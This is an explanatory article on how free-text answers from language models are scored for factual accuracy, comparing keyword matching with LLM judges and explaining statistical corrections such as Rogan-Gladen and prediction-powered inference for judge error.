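# Scoring the factual accuracy of model answers: keyword matching and language-model judges

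## How a free-text answer is marked right or wrong

Researchers often test what a language model knows by asking it factual questions, which it answers in its own words. People mark these answers well but slowly, so researchers usually use software instead. A keyword scorer is a program that marks an answer correct if its text matches, contains, or overlaps enough with a reference answer, which is the answer or list of accepted answers that the dataset supplies for the question. An LLM judge is a second large language model (LLM) that is given the answer and a set of instructions and returns a verdict.

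Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Judging Against the Reference*. For each question *q*, the dataset supplies a reference answer *r*, the model under test produces a candidate answer *c*, and the judge returns a verdict that depends on all three. The model's accuracy is the share of questions with the verdict "correct". A keyword scorer is simpler because it ignores *q* and only compares the strings *r* and *c*.

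Both kinds of scorer normally check whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, which can itself be wrong or incomplete. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. They kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and from the mismatches they estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, reputable sources disagreed, or more than one answer was right. Other reference answers are correct but too narrow. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) cite a question about the former name of Beijing. The dataset accepts "Peking" but does not list "Jicheng",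 which is also a good answer.

Correctness in this sense differs from faithfulness, which is whether an answer is supported by the documents that many systems give the model along with the question. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) illustrates the difference with a question about where the band One Direction is from. The model's answer is correct because it names London, England, which matches the reference, but it is only partly faithful because it adds Mullingar, which is true but absent from the supplied passages. An answer that copies an error from a document is faithful but incorrect. The discussion below covers correctness.

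### Keyword scorers

Most keyword scorers first normalise both texts so that trivial differences do not count. The usual steps go back to the reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016) and have barely changed; *BOS Summary* (2026) still applies them. The evaluation code in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) converts everything to lower case, deletes all punctuation, deletes "a", "an" and "the" as whole words, and reduces each run of spaces to one, in that order, so "The F.B.I." becomes "fbi".

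This normalisation is crude and produces some odd results. Deleting punctuation removes decimal points, so "3.5 million" and "35 million" become identical. Deleting articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". Deleting hyphens turns "s-block" into "sblock", which no longer matches "s block". Kamalloo and colleagues found mismatches of this kind among correct answers that string matching had rejected. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises researchers to choose rules that suit the task and settle them before seeing the model's mistakes, rather than patch them as errors turn up.

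**Exact match** marks an answer correct when, after normalisation, it is identical to one of the reference answers. This is strict even for people. In *SQuAD*, only 77.0% of one person's answers exactly matched those of others, mostly because someone had added or omitted an inessential phrase ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough").

**Contains** matching is looser. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as correct under this method if at least one reference answer appears anywhere in it, ignoring case. This suits chat models, which seldom reply with only a name, but it ignores the rest of the answer. If the reference is "Peking", both "It was Peking" and "It was never Peking" pass. "Nigeria" also passes when the reference is "Niger", unless the program checks word boundaries.

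A **regular expression** is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Dataset builders can write the reference answer as a pattern that covers the variants they foresee, as they did for CuratedTREC, an older question set that Kamalloo and colleagues re-examined. Evaluators also use patterns to extract the answer from a longer output before scoring it. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told each model to end with "Final answer:" and scored only what came after those words. This kind of scorer can mark an answer wrong because the model ignored the format and the program found nothing to score, or because the extracted text was right but did not match the reference. Neither failure is evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

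**Token F1** gives partial credit. The program splits both normalised texts into words, or tokens, and counts the words they share; a repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both. Precision *P* is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the answer. Recall *R* is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which works out as twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. If there are several references, the answer gets its highest score against any of them. "One Direction are from London, England" has six words and shares both words of the reference "London, England", so P = 2/6, R = 1 and F1 = 4/8 = 0.5. Exact match gives the same reply zero.

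**ROUGE-L** comes from *ROUGE* (2004), a software package for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. Instead of all shared words, it counts those in the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision, recall and their combination are then calculated as before. Researchers use different cut-offs to turn the score into a verdict. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts an answer as correct when ROUGE-L exceeds 0.3. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) uses a cut-off of 0.5, and also accepts answers that a separate similarity model rates above 0.5. The choice of cut-off can affect findings. *Semantic Density* (2024), which proposes a way to estimate a model's confidence, tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. As the cut-off rose, its own method's results generally improved, while those of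 most competing methods got worse.

A cut-off on overlap also limits how long a passing answer can be. If an answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L is 2m / (n + m), which exceeds a cut-off *t* only if n is smaller than m(2/t − 1). The answer must therefore be less than about 5.7 times the length of the reference at a cut-off of 0.3, and less than three times at 0.5. With a one-word reference, a correct six-word sentence fails at 0.3.

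### LLM judges

An LLM judge follows instructions written in ordinary language. The shortest prompts contain little more than the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. Kamalloo and colleagues used a four-line prompt that added only "Is candidate correct?" The SimpleQA prompt of Wei and colleagues is more than a page long. It states the task, lists three grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) and works through sample answers for each. It then gives rules for awkward cases. A misspelt name is acceptable if it is clearly the same name. An answer may leave out what the question already implies, so "San Francisco" is accepted for "San Francisco, California". A number has to be right to the last significant figure of the reference. The prompt ends with the new question, its reference answer and the candidate answer. A revised prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) includes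 an accepted range with each numeric reference, so the judge only has to check whether the number falls inside it.

The definition of "correct" varies between grading prompts. Under SimpleQA's rules, a hedged answer is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. For example, if a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and says that it is not sure but most people would answer Malia and Sasha, the answer is correct, while "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect. The much shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) classes any incomplete answer as incorrect. *AMA-Bench* (2026) has its judge consider completeness and relevance as well as factual correctness, so a true but brief answer may fail there even if it would pass under another prompt.

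Some judges get no reference answer, so they have to know the answer or work it out. The template for this case in *VerifyBench* (2025) contains a mathematics problem, a proposed solution and a request for analysis followed by a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that a judge without a reference often made the same mistake as the answer it was grading, even when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. The paper's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem in a separate step and then to put that solution into the grading prompt as the reference.

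A reference answer helps only if the judge grades against it. When Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with false ones, many judges relied on what they had learned in training and marked answers that matched the false reference as wrong.

The judge outputs text, which a small program has to turn into a mark. Wei and colleagues ask for only a single letter, and *AMA-Bench* asks for one token, yes or no. Other set-ups let the judge reason first and look for the verdict at the end. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by default requests reasoning and then "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", which a regular expression extracts. According to *model graded*, UK AISI's documentation page for this scorer, anyone who changes that format must also change the pattern. The page also explains that if the researcher names no grader, the model under test grades its own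 answers. This fallback is easy to overlook, and in an experiment that alters the model, the altered model could end up as the judge.

Three-way verdicts can be turned into a score in more than one way. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *SimpleQA Verified*, reports the share of all questions answered correctly. Google's method takes the harmonic mean of that share and the share correct among attempted questions, also called F1 because it applies the formula above to whole questions. The choice of score can make a large difference. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o got 38.2% of all questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude declined 35.0% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1.0%, so their harmonic means are closer, at 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude.

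### Six answers to one question

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) illustrate the weakness of string matching in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with a model that writes "the FBI" when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Suppose the question was which US agency J. Edgar Hoover led until his death in 1972. The table below marks six possible replies. Both overlap scores use normalised words, and the regular expression accepts either the full name or "FBI". The last column shows the correct verdict under SimpleQA's rules, which a real judge will not always return.

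| Reply | Exact match | Contains | Regular expression | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "The Federal Bureau of Investigation." | correct | correct | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | correct |
| Paraphrased: "The FBI." | wrong | wrong | correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | correct |
| Correct, in a long sentence: "J. Edgar Hoover led the Federal Bureau of Investigation until he died in May 1972." | wrong | correct | correct | 0.44 | 0.44 | correct |
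| Negated: "It was not the Federal Bureau of Investigation." | wrong | correct | correct | 0.73 | 0.73 | wrong |
| Hedged: "Either the Federal Bureau of Investigation or the Central Intelligence Agency." | wrong | correct | correct | 0.62 | 0.62 | wrong |
| Fluent but wrong: "Hoover led the Bureau of Prisons, a federal agency." | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.55 | 0.36 | wrong |

Exact match accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects two of the three right ones. Contains matching accepts the correct long sentence, but the same rule also accepts the negated and hedged replies. The regular expression also accepts "FBI", because someone anticipated that answer when writing it.

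The overlap scores do worst here. They penalize "not" no more than any other extra word, so the short denial scores higher than the long correct sentence. With a cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks five of the six replies correct, and the only one it rejects is right. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 rejects the Bureau of Prisons reply but also the long correct sentence. The two overlap scores differ only on the Bureau of Prisons reply, which shares "federal", "bureau" and "of" with the reference, but only "bureau of" in the same order.

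Whether a hedged reply deserves credit is a matter of convention, and SimpleQA's rules give it none. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst, and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect.

### Measuring a scorer against people

How often each error occurs depends on the answers that a model really gives. To find out, researchers have people mark a sample of answers that the scorer has also marked, and count the four possible combinations. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) does this for an LLM judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Scaled to 1,000 answers, its counts are:

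| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Judge: wrong | 108 | 271 | 379 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that a scorer marks correct, here 612/720 = 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong, here 271/280 = 0.97. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.82. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge in this table is strict, in that it marks very few wrong answers correct but marks 15% of correct answers wrong, for example when an answer is true but less specific than the reference.

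Raw agreement is the share of answers on which judge and people coincide, (612 + 271)/1,000 = 88.3%. Some of that would arise by luck, since two raters who both mark most answers correct will often coincide without reading anything. *Kappa* subtracts the lucky part. In the formula that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) gives,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. People marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the judge 62.1%, so p_e = 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553, and kappa = (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.74. Opinions vary on what counts as good; the same paper treats values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate.

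Raw agreement misleads most when nearly all the answers are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a scorer marks 880 of those correct, along with 80 of the 100 wrong ones. It agrees with people on 880 + 20 = 900 answers, or 90%, but its specificity is 0.20, its J is 0.18 and its kappa is 0.24. A program that marked every answer correct would also reach 90% agreement, with a J and a kappa of zero.

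A judge's rate of accuracy or agreement can be misleading when most responses deserve the same verdict. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The first judge was right 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the first found only 57% of the violations, while the second found 76%. Youden's J, which gives equal weight to accuracy on violations and accuracy on safe responses, ranks the second judge higher, at 0.61 against 0.49. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, judges working without a reference agreed with one another on 92.6% of verdicts, but their mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56.

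Collot and colleagues object that kappa measures consistency between raters when the aim is accuracy against a known truth, and that it changes with the proportion of correct answers. For example, if 95% of the answers were correct and the legal judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.35, while J would remain 0.82. A kappa from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to another unless the paper also gives the four counts.

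### Scores in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, and three of their methods depend on marking answers. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model generates text, for instance one meant to make it more truthful, and compare accuracy with and without the change. Steering may also make answers longer or more hedged, and the scorers in the table of six replies disagree about such answers. In fact editing, researchers change a stored fact so that the model gives a new answer. They often choose a false answer for the experiment, and an LLM judge then has to accept a statement it has learned is untrue. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as correctness from the activations. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs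 to predict whether a model's forecasts were correct, using labels from an LLM judge that compared each forecast with the known outcome. Such a probe learns from the scorer's labels, so it can pick up the scorer's systematic errors along with whatever the activations contain about correctness.

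## How scoring errors distort a measured difference

A scorer's sensitivity and specificity determine, on average, how far its scores stray from the truth. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The scorer recognises some of these correct answers, which make up a × sensitivity of the whole set. It also accepts some wrong answers, which make up (1 − a) × (1 − specificity). The expected measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

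m = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

This is why the legal judge discussed above marked only 62.1% of answers correct when 72.0% were. Collecting the terms that contain *a* gives a more useful form:

m = (1 − specificity) + J × a

The score rises in a straight line with true accuracy, starting at 1 − specificity for a model that gets everything wrong and gaining only J points for each extra point of true accuracy. An imperfect scorer therefore tends to overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overstates true accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

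### Equal and unequal errors

Most experiments compare two conditions, such as a model with and without steering. If the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

m₁ − m₀ = J × (a₁ − a₀)

The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J. With the judge from the last example, whose J is 0.6, a true gain of 5 points appears as 3. As long as J is above zero, the measured difference has the right sign on average, and a true difference of zero stays at zero. But the smaller measured difference takes more questions to detect.

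Unequal scorer error means that sensitivity or specificity differs between the two conditions. The measured difference then has two further terms:

m₁ − m₀ = J₀ × (a₁ − a₀) + a₁ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − a₁) × (change in specificity)

J₀ is the scorer's J in the first condition, and each change is the second condition minus the first. Statisticians were describing the effects of such misclassification in the 1950s, as Li notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026). The extra terms do not depend on whether the model improved, so they can create a difference where none exists. They can also cancel a real difference, or reverse it if they are larger in magnitude than J₀ × (a₁ − a₀) and have the opposite sign.

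A change in the scorer's sensitivity affects the measured difference in proportion to the share of correct answers, and a change in its specificity does so in proportion to the share of wrong ones. The main danger is therefore that the scorer starts missing correct answers on an easy dataset or accepting wrong answers on a hard one.

### Steering with no effect

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards truthfulness and the steering does nothing for accuracy, which is 60% with and without it. It does make the answers wordier. A keyword scorer now misses more of the correct answers, and its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while its specificity stays at 0.98. An LLM judge still recognises 97% of correct answers, but the extra text makes wrong answers more persuasive, and its specificity falls from 0.92 to 0.86. These error rates are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 answers, 600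 are correct and 400 wrong in each condition:

| Scorer and condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer, unsteered | 540 | 8 | 54.8% |
| Keyword scorer, steered | 480 | 8 | 48.8% |
| LLM judge, unsteered | 582 | 32 | 61.4% |
| LLM judge, steered | 582 | 56 | 63.8% |

Steering appears to lower accuracy by 6 points with the keyword scorer and raise it by 2.4 points with the judge, but both differences come entirely from scoring errors.

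The same error rates can hide or reverse a real effect. If steering truly raised accuracy from 60% to 67.7%, the keyword scorer would show no change. If it raised accuracy only to 65%, the keyword scorer would show a loss of 2.1 points. The judge's errors shift the measured difference upward instead, so a true fall from 60% to 58% would look like a gain of 0.7 points.

Scoring more questions does not remove the scoring errors. It narrows the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, but around the wrong number. With enough questions, both false effects become statistically significant. Here the two scorers give contradictory results, which should alert a careful researcher. If their errors ran in the same direction, both scorers would show a false effect in that direction, and the results would not conflict.

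Something similar happened when Li tested LLM judges on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. An automatic check of the final state of the shop's database put GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o was 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

Li traces much of this to Claude's habit of calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy prohibited. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. The database check did not test for it. The judge cited the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting successful Claude conversations, and in none of those for GPT-4o. These rejections were defensible because the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, but they made a difference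 in habit count as a difference in success. Steering can also change a model's habits.

### When the scorer treats both conditions alike

A scorer can distort a comparison even if it isn't biased toward either condition, because some questions are harder to grade than others and a treatment may change which questions the model gets right.

A true difference in accuracy comes only from discordant pairs, the questions that the model answers correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other. Suppose steering fixes 50 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 50 others, so accuracy does not change. Suppose also that J is 0.9 on the questions it fixes, perhaps because they ask for names, and 0.5 on the questions it spoils, which ask for explanations. The expected measured change is 50 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.5 = 20 answers, a gain of 2 percentage points. The scorer has the same error rates for steered and unsteered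 answers to any single question, but its overall sensitivity and specificity differ between the conditions.

If J is the same on gained and lost questions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by that J, which may be lower than the scorer's average. Li found a similar drop in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' attempts at tasks that experts had labelled as successes or failures. Judges had a mean J of 0.67 on tasks where two agents had the same outcome, but 0.55 on tasks where one succeeded and the other failed. Errors in the experts' labels may explain part of the gap, because a mislabelled task is more likely to look like one where the agents' outcomes differed. Still, a J averaged over all questions may be too high to use for a comparison.

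### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a scorer's error rates are known, the formula for measured accuracy can be run backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges:

estimated a = (m + specificity − 1) / J

For the keyword scorer on steered text, this gives (0.488 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.60, the true accuracy. On unsteered text it gives (0.548 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, again 0.60. The false effect disappears, provided each condition's score is corrected with that condition's own error rates.

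Researchers estimate these rates from an audit set (many papers call it a calibration set), a sample of answers that both people and the scorer have marked. The set must contain enough correct answers to estimate sensitivity and enough wrong ones to estimate specificity. The proportion of correct answers need not match the test data, so a researcher may collect extra wrong answers.

The corrected figure inherits the uncertainty of the audit. For *n* scored answers and an audit set with *n_right* correct and *n_wrong* wrong answers, its approximate variance is

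[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/n_wrong + a² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n_right] / J²

Scoring more answers reduces only the first term. The other two depend on how many answers people have marked. Because of the division by J², halving J doubles the width of the interval, other things being equal.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate that an audit set needs about 200 answers, half of them correct, for a 95% interval shorter than 10 percentage points. This estimate is for their main example, in which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the test set is unlimited and the measured accuracy is 30%. The example is unusually easy because a measured accuracy of 30% with this judge corresponds to a true accuracy of about zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula above gives an interval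 about 18 points long with 200 audited answers, and shortening it to 10 points takes about 640.

The researcher can save some labels by dividing them well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues first mark a pilot sample of about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates. They then set the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the audit set to about

(1/m − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

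With the same judge and a measured accuracy of 50%, the ratio is 1.73, so an audit of 200 answers should contain about 127 wrong answers and 73 correct ones. The rule allocates more answers to estimating whichever error rate contributes more to the uncertainty.

Their simulations used 1,000 scored and 200 audited answers and were repeated 10,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as they should. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values where the raw score happened to be nearly right.

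Results on real data were more mixed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies, and tried to recover the order of six models from an LLM judge's choices. In each of 100 trials, they audited a random 10% of the comparisons to correct the judge's scores. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the exact order, while the corrected scores gave it in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the exact order in 86% of trials and the corrected scores in only 46%. The correction helped GPT-4.1 only when the audit covered 40% of the data. When a judge's errors are small, a correction based on a small audit can add more noise than the bias it removes.

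If people must mark answers anyway, ignoring the scorer and averaging their marks may give a better estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of scored answers is unlimited, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can beat the human marks alone only when both rates exceed about 0.85 (a J above 0.71). None of seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general form of this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which also tests preferences between replies. Checking a short factual answer against a reference is often easier than predicting a preference, so these results may be too pessimistic for factual questions.

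### Prediction-powered inference

The alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human marks and uses the scorer to improve them. In the version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduce in *PPI++*, the estimate for a simple average such as accuracy is

estimated a = h + λ × (m_rest − m_audit)

Here *h* is the share of audited answers that people marked correct, *m_audit* is the share of the same answers that the scorer marked correct, and *m_rest* is the share of unaudited answers that the scorer marked correct. The weight λ (lambda) controls how much the scorer's marks count.

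Suppose people audit 200 steered answers from the earlier example and mark 62% of them correct, when the true accuracy is 60%. The keyword scorer accepts 50.5% of these but only 48.8% of a very large remaining set, so the audited answers were evidently a little easier than average. With λ at 0.75, the estimate becomes 0.62 + 0.75 × (0.488 − 0.505), or about 60.7%. The scorer's low sensitivity doesn't distort the estimate, because it lowers *m_rest* and *m_audit* equally and cancels in the subtraction.

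This cancellation requires the audited answers to be a random sample of those under evaluation, or at least to come from the same distribution. An audit set of unsteered answers therefore cannot be used for steered ones. With Rogan-Gladen, the researcher can add extra wrong answers to the audit set, but here that would require adjusting the formula.

The best λ is the one that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it in terms of J:

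λ = a(1 − a) × J / [(1 + r) × m(1 − m)]

where *r* is the number of audited answers divided by the number of unaudited ones. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human marks. The original form of prediction-powered inference (PPI) fixed λ at 1 and lacked this protection. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), it does worse than the human marks alone when the variance of the scorer's verdicts is more than twice their covariance with the truth. At a true accuracy of 50% and with equal sensitivity and specificity, this happens when J is below 0.5.

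The table below applies the variance formulas to a model with a true accuracy of 50%. It assumes equal sensitivity and specificity, 200 audited answers (100 of them correct) and an unlimited number of scored answers. The entries are half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| J | Human marks alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI, λ = 1 | PPI++, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
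| 0.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the scorer is excellent, but with a poor scorer Rogan-Gladen gives an interval too wide to be useful, while PPI++ gives roughly the same interval as the human marks alone. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the scorer is imperfect, and that no standard estimator beats PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. In their simulations, with at most 200 audited answers out of 2,000, Rogan-Gladen intervals at J = 0.2 were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, an even larger gap than in the table.

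They also tried both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, where their two LLM judges had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With about 40 to 50 audited comparisons, Rogan-Gladen gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which rule out almost nothing, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

Even PPI++ needs many audited answers to measure a small difference precisely. For the judge in the steering example, the formulas show that narrowing the interval around the difference to ±2.4 points takes about 1,000 audited answers per condition with Rogan-Gladen, about 770 with PPI++, and about 3,200 with human marks alone. These figures assume that the audited questions differ between the conditions.

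Auditing the same questions in both conditions usually takes fewer labels, but adding a scorer then reduces the uncertainty less. Two versions of a system tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a scorer helps only if it can detect where they differ. Li tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real software bugs and automatic tests check the result. With 80 audited tasks, intervals from the test results alone averaged 14.9 points wide. Adding an LLM judge through PPI++ narrowed them to 14.2 points, while PPI with λ fixed at 1 widened them to 19.8.

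### A true gain measured as a large loss

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when a researcher audits one model and applies the resulting error rates to another. Reusing the rates is tempting with the Rogan-Gladen correction because additional models then need no new human labels.

In Fiedler's simulations, the second model is truly 5 points more accurate than the first, and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity for each model. One set varies J for the first model and keeps J for the second 0.05 higher. Raw scores are biased throughout, though only slightly when J is high. Rogan-Gladen intervals with a shared audit set miss the true difference too often even at moderate J, and more often as J falls. Giving each model its own audit set removes most of this bias but makes the estimates much noisier. PPI++ intervals with separate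 audit sets contain the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

The other set of simulations holds the first model's J at 0.3 and widens the gap between the models' J values from zero to 0.3. The bias of shared Rogan-Gladen grows steadily as the gap widens. At a gap of 0.3, it is larger than the bias of the raw scores, and the method's intervals contain the true value less often. PPI++ remains stable. These conditions are favourable, since the simulated data meet all the assumptions behind the formulas except the one about sharing.

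Fiedler then compares two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The answer key determines which answers are correct. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, see the question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and decide whether the reasoning leads to the correct answer. They get no reference answer. A random third of the questions forms the audit set, and the rest form the test set.

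In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a true difference of +4.8 points. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores gave a difference of −12.7 points (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9). The Rogan-Gladen correction, using error rates from Qwen's answers, changed this to −33.0 points (interval −49.3 to −19.4). With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the raw difference was −11.5 points and the corrected difference −21.8, and both intervals were also entirely below zero.

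The formula for unequal errors shows where this came from. Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 0.40 and 0.35. Taking Qwen as the first condition, the true gain contributes 0.38 × 4.8 = +1.8 points, the change in sensitivity contributes 0.766 × (−24.2) = −18.5, and the change in specificity contributes about +1.1. The total is −15.6, near the −12.7 that Fiedler observed; sampling error accounts for the rest. Both judges marked the same 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers as correct, which suggests that the cause was how Gemma 3 wrote them rather than a bias in one judge.

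The results below are for the four subjects that Fiedler tested, with Mistral Large as judge. All figures are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. Rogan-Gladen with separate audit sets used twice as many human labels as the other two corrections.

| Subject | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's audit set | Rogan-Gladen, separate audit sets | PPI++, separate audit sets |
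|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

Using one audit set for both models moved the estimated difference further from the truth in all four subjects. Separate audit sets made the Rogan-Gladen correction less biased but too noisy to use; in biology, its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 percentage points. In law, the raw scores gave almost exactly the right difference, but only because their errors happened to cancel. They put the models at 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%.

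PPI++ came closest overall, but it overstated the difference in biology by about 10 points, and three of its four biology intervals (two judges, two sizes of audit set) were entirely above the true value. The likely reason is that, by chance, the audited third of the questions suited Gemma 3 better than the rest did. The error rates that Fiedler reports fit an audit set in which Gemma 3 was right on 193 of 239 questions and Qwen on 163, a gap of 12.6 points. A scorer with a high J could have corrected for this, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the audit.

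Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model, the difference between the two values, and confidence intervals for all of them. In biology, researchers could clearly see the problem from these figures, because the J values differed by 0.29 and the interval for the difference was far from zero. In mathematics they would have missed it, because that interval included zero, yet both the raw and the shared Rogan-Gladen estimates were clearly negative for models that were almost tied.

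### Whether one audit set can serve several models

Lee, Zeng and colleagues argue for reusing an audit set, because human labels are expensive and test data keep arriving from models of differing accuracy. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid with a reused set as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the audit set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not, because PPI requires the two sets to have the same mix of correct and wrong answers.

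Fiedler and Li reply that error rates do change from model to model. An audit set from the wrong model then leaves a bias in the corrected accuracy equal to

[a × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − a) × (change in specificity)] / J

where J belongs to the audited model. The correction undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the unequal error. In the steering example, applying the unsteered error rates to both conditions turns the keyword scorer's false loss of 6.0 points into 6.8, and the judge's false gain of 2.4 into 2.7. These are small increases because both scorers have a high J. At a J of 0.2, the same unequal errors would grow fivefold.

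PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ uses another model's audit set, its estimate is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which reduces the formula to Rogan-Gladen.

Li measured the error in estimated score differences for 20 pairs of successive coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using three judges. The difference in raw judge scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new agent's score with the old agent's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases. Part of the increase was noise from dividing by a small J. In simulations where the judge had the same error rates for all agents, the correction still multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. In two other datasets, it multiplied the error by about 1.5 and 4.

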